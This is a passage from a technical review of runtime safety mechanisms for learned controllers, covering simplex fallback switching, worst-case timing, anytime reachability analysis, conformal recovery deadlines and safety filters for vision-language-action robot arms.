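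Malik proves that this rule keeps the plant safe if the fallback can recover from every state in which it may have to take over. Malik also assumes that the fallback takes over instantly, so the designer of a real system would have to add the handover time. In simulation, two schedulers that used only the distance between the cars broke the safety limit, while Malik's did not. A scheduler that predicted the cars' motion at every reading was equally safe, but its calculation took 121 microseconds instead of 2. The simulations were an easy test, because in most settings Malik's scheduler never needed to request a replacement.

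### Average and worst running times

Average running times are a poor basis for a delay budget. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* reports tests of a wheeled delivery robot with a control period of 50 milliseconds. Over 81,749 cycles, its switching logic took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the slowest cycle, about 147 times as long. The slowest cycle still used less than a tenth of the period. If ten such checks ran in series, however, a budget based on the average would allow 0.3 milliseconds in total, while one based on the slowest cycle would allow 41 milliseconds.

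The slowest measured cycle is not a proven limit either. If the cycles are independent, an even slower one could occur as often as once in every 27,000 cycles (at 95 per cent confidence), or about once every 23 minutes at 20 cycles a second. The team used an Intel Core i7 processor, and a smaller computer would probably be slower. They call for a formal timing analysis to explain the gap between the average and the worst case.

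Slow cycles may also coincide with danger. The switching logic tests the robot's backup controllers one at a time until it finds one that could recover the robot. It therefore tests all of them when none could recover the robot, which is when the robot needs to switch.

### Choosing among several backups

The robot must stay within 1 metre of a path along a pavement. One of its backups drives at 1 metre per second and can recover from more states. The other drives at 1.5 metres per second and recovers sooner on average. Before the robot runs, the team calculates which states each backup can recover from without breaking the 1-metre limit, separately for different ranges of path curvature. They also record the longest time each backup may need. In every control period, the switching logic then follows these steps:

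1. It predicts where the learned controller's command would take the robot.
2. It tests the backups on the predicted state, starting with the one that has the shortest worst-case recovery time. It considers only the curvatures that the robot could meet during that recovery.
3. If a backup could recover from the predicted state, the command goes to the motors and the logic remembers that backup.
4. If none could, the remembered backup takes over.
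5. During the recovery, the logic changes to a faster backup as soon as that one could complete it. It never changes to a slower one, so the backups cannot alternate.

Step 4 is safe if the model is accurate, because the remembered backup has already passed the test for the state the robot is now in.

The team ran 1,000 simulations of each arrangement, with a conventional controller of the same type as the backups in place of the learned controller. In each run, they reversed this controller's steering for three seconds. With both backups available, the robot was on average 0.44 metres from the path when a backup took over, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres for the single backups. Recovery took 2.5 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for the slower backup alone and 2.3 for the faster one. The robot never strayed more than a metre from the path. Having both backups therefore let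 the robot stray slightly further before a backup took over, without making recoveries much longer.

The same logic failed on the real robot when it predicted only one period ahead, and the robot strayed by up to 11.4 metres. The model left out wheel slip and the time the motors take to respond. Predicting ten periods ahead was enough with either backup alone. With both, the robot exceeded the limit in three of 43 interventions, and in those three the logic had switched directly to the faster backup. Predicting fifteen periods ahead kept the robot within 0.69 metres of the path in every test. The logic thus had to predict 0.75 seconds ahead, although it usually took less than a thousandth of that time to run.

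For the learned controller, the team then used a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. The look-ahead was twelve periods. In three runs on an urban track, the backups intervened about once per run, for around a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. The result is promising, but three runs cannot show that twelve periods are always enough.

### Reachability analysis that can stop at any time

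The delivery robot's logic looks up regions that the team computed beforehand. Calculating the reachable set during operation takes longer, and the time varies with the situation. In *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, Bak, Johnson, Caccamo and Sha deal with this by using an anytime algorithm, which keeps improving its answer for as long as it runs.

*Online Reachability Analysis and Space Convexification for Autonomous Racing* (2023), which builds on their work, explains that the algorithm encloses the reachable states in boxes. For each short time step, it finds how fast each face of the box could move outwards and shifts the face at least as far as that speed would carry it. The box may be too large, but it never leaves out a state the plant could reach. After a pass, the algorithm can start again with shorter steps, which give a tighter box.

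Suppose a robot is 1 metre from its path, and its deviation grows at a rate per second equal to its current size. The limit is 1.75 metres, and the check covers the next half second. With a single step, the largest deviation B inside the box must satisfy B = 1 + 0.5B, so the bound is 2 metres. Two steps of a quarter of a second lower the bound to 1.78 metres, and four steps lower it to 1.71. The true maximum is 1.65 metres, so the robot stays within the limit, but of these three checks only the one with four steps confirms it.

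If the timer stops the algorithm after the second pass, the bound is still above the limit, so the switching logic must use the backup, even though the third pass would have shown that the robot was safe. Too little computing time therefore causes a false alarm here rather than a missed hazard, provided that the first pass finishes in time and the starting box includes every state the plant may reach while the algorithm runs. A faster processor lets the learned controller keep control more often.

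Bak and his colleagues ran the algorithm on ARM processors and small Atmel AVR microcontrollers. According to the journal version, this was the first such calculation run in real time on embedded hardware. The algorithm's results become more precise the longer it runs, but that does not guarantee a first answer by a deadline. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* addresses the missing guarantee with the version mentioned in the pendulum case, whose lowest proven time limit was 32.9 milliseconds. A car at 25.7 metres per second travels 0.85 metres in that time.

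*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies the method to a car that shares the road with an opponent. The switching logic selects a safety controller if the car's reachable set touches an obstacle or overlaps the opponent's. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) moves most of the work to the design stage. Its certificates cover only the recovery manoeuvre. While the robot runs, the computer has to evaluate a distance formula and solve for a single number, the switching time.

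### How long a controller may take to recover

A backup can also take over too early. Suppose a fault reverses one of a spacecraft's actuators, so that a command to turn left turns it right. An adaptive controller can infer the fault from the spacecraft's response and compensate, but the spacecraft may turn the wrong way first. A latched safety layer that reacts to the first bad movement would shut out the controller before it could compensate.

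In *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, Shojaei (2026) tested such a controller in simulation. It recovered from 97.8 per cent of faults that reversed an actuator and 94.4 per cent of faults that changed an actuator's strength, when the faults were within the range used in training. A conventional controller that did not account for faults recovered from none. Shojaei found that a latched safety layer could suppress even this learned controller, and gave the controller a recovery deadline instead. The controller then remained "94.5% autonomous", and the safety layer still caught the cases where it failed to recover.

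The deadline comes from split conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no assumption about how recovery times are distributed. In a simple version, engineers sort the recovery times from n successful trials from shortest to longest. To allow for at least 95 per cent of recoveries, they set the deadline to the time at position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 trials, this is the 95th shortest time. If the next recovery comes from the same conditions as the trials, its time is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 times, so it has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the deadline. With fewer than 19 trials, the method cannot give a deadline at this level.

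The guarantee does not extend to new conditions, which matters for Shojaei's controller because a retrained version recovered from only 57 to 67 per cent of faults outside the original training range. The 95 per cent is an average over all faults, so a deadline can be long enough for almost every minor fault and still cut off most recoveries from a rare, severe one. It is also an average over possible sets of trials, so the deadline from one set of 99 might cover 91 per cent of recoveries, or 98.

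A deadline based on successful recoveries limits false alarms, in which the backup replaces a controller that would have recovered, but it does not show that the plant stays safe until the deadline. That has to be calculated from the safety margin. Suppose the spacecraft can turn 30 degrees further before the backup can no longer recover it, it drifts at up to half a degree per second, and the backup needs 4 seconds to take over. The safety layer can then wait at most 30/0.5 − 4 = 56 seconds before starting the switch. A statistical deadline of 40 seconds can therefore be used in full, but one of 70 seconds must be shortened to 56.

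The backup controller also needs a deadline. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a method for designing a set of backups, one for each of several control periods. Each backup must return the plant to its normal operating region within a fixed time, without leaving a larger safe region on the way. A longer control period uses less processor time, so the computer can choose a backup that fits the processor time available.

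### Slow plans and fast filters on robot arms

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, are too slow to compute a new command in every control period. They usually produce several actions at once, called a chunk, and a faster filter checks the movements as the robot carries them out.

Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, timed a robot's learned model and its safety filter on a laptop. The model takes 177.3 milliseconds to produce ten actions, which the robot carries out at 50-millisecond intervals. Before each action, the filter adjusts the command to keep the gripper, wrist and forearm away from an object they must not touch. The filter took a median of 2.0 milliseconds, and no more than 2.2 milliseconds in 99 per cent of runs. Every fifth step, another program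 spends about 3 milliseconds updating the object's position from camera images.

Averaged over ten actions, the total delay is 20.3 milliseconds per control period, well under the 50 available. In practice, though, the model's delay comes all at once. If the robot requests the next chunk only after finishing the last, it stalls for 177 milliseconds, or about three and a half periods. Requesting the chunk earlier would avoid the stall, but the model would then plan from older images. The 99th percentile also excludes the slowest 1% of steps, which occur on average once every five seconds.

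A real robot arm touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without. In simulations with stationary and moving objects, the filter reduced the share of runs with robot contact from 54 to 13 per cent.

Faster updates would not have prevented most of the remaining collisions. In simulation, updating the object's position at every step worked no better than updating it once a second, because the estimate was off by almost 5 centimetres either way. The design also has a serious gap in that the robot carries out the model's original command if the filter cannot find a safe one. Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore present the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee, and suggest adding a safe fallback.

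In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) run the model, the safety function and the filter at different rates on a real arm. The model produces a chunk of 16 actions ten times a second, and the system joins these into a continuous path. The computer uses a map of occupied space from depth cameras and lidars to calculate a safety function 40 times a second. The function is zero on obstacle surfaces and positive in free space. The filter runs 150 times a second and follows the model's path as closely as the latest safety function allows, so it can respond to a new obstacle without waiting for the next chunk.

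The filter cannot respond to a change in the scene until the safety function has been updated, and a finer map makes each update slower. On a powerful graphics card, the full calculation took 6.5 milliseconds on average with cells 3 centimetres wide, but 262 milliseconds with cells 1 centimetre wide. A hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 26 centimetres in 262 milliseconds, far more than the 2 centimetres of precision gained. The team used the coarse map for the whole workspace and the fine one only around the task, which took 8.5 milliseconds.

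The other waits are longer than this calculation. If only the lidar can see the hand, the system may wait 50 milliseconds for the next scan, 25 for the next safety function and 7 for the next filter cycle. Including the calculation, the arm may take about 90 milliseconds to begin responding, during which the hand moves about 9 centimetres. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that this delay limits how fast an obstacle may move, but give no maximum speed. In the published trial, the arm completed two tasks while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace, and the safety function stayed positive throughout.

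Engineers disagree about whether to filter single actions or whole chunks. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) adjusts the entire chunk in one calculation, because correcting each action separately can break up a coherent movement. Wilkinson and colleagues object that a filter that acts only on chunks cannot respond well to an obstacle that appears later. Their design keeps the chunk as a path to follow and checks the movement along it. This addresses both concerns, but the arm can still get stuck when the task needs a longer detour than the model has planned.

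Some learned filters are too slow for this arrangement. The one in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) takes more than four times its 50-millisecond control period when it searches for a safe action close to the model's. In its tests, the simulator paused until the filter finished, which hid the delay's effect on safety. On a real robot, the filter would have to use a faster mode that switches directly to a learned safe action. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) includes maximum latency among the figures that developers must report for a runtime safety layer.
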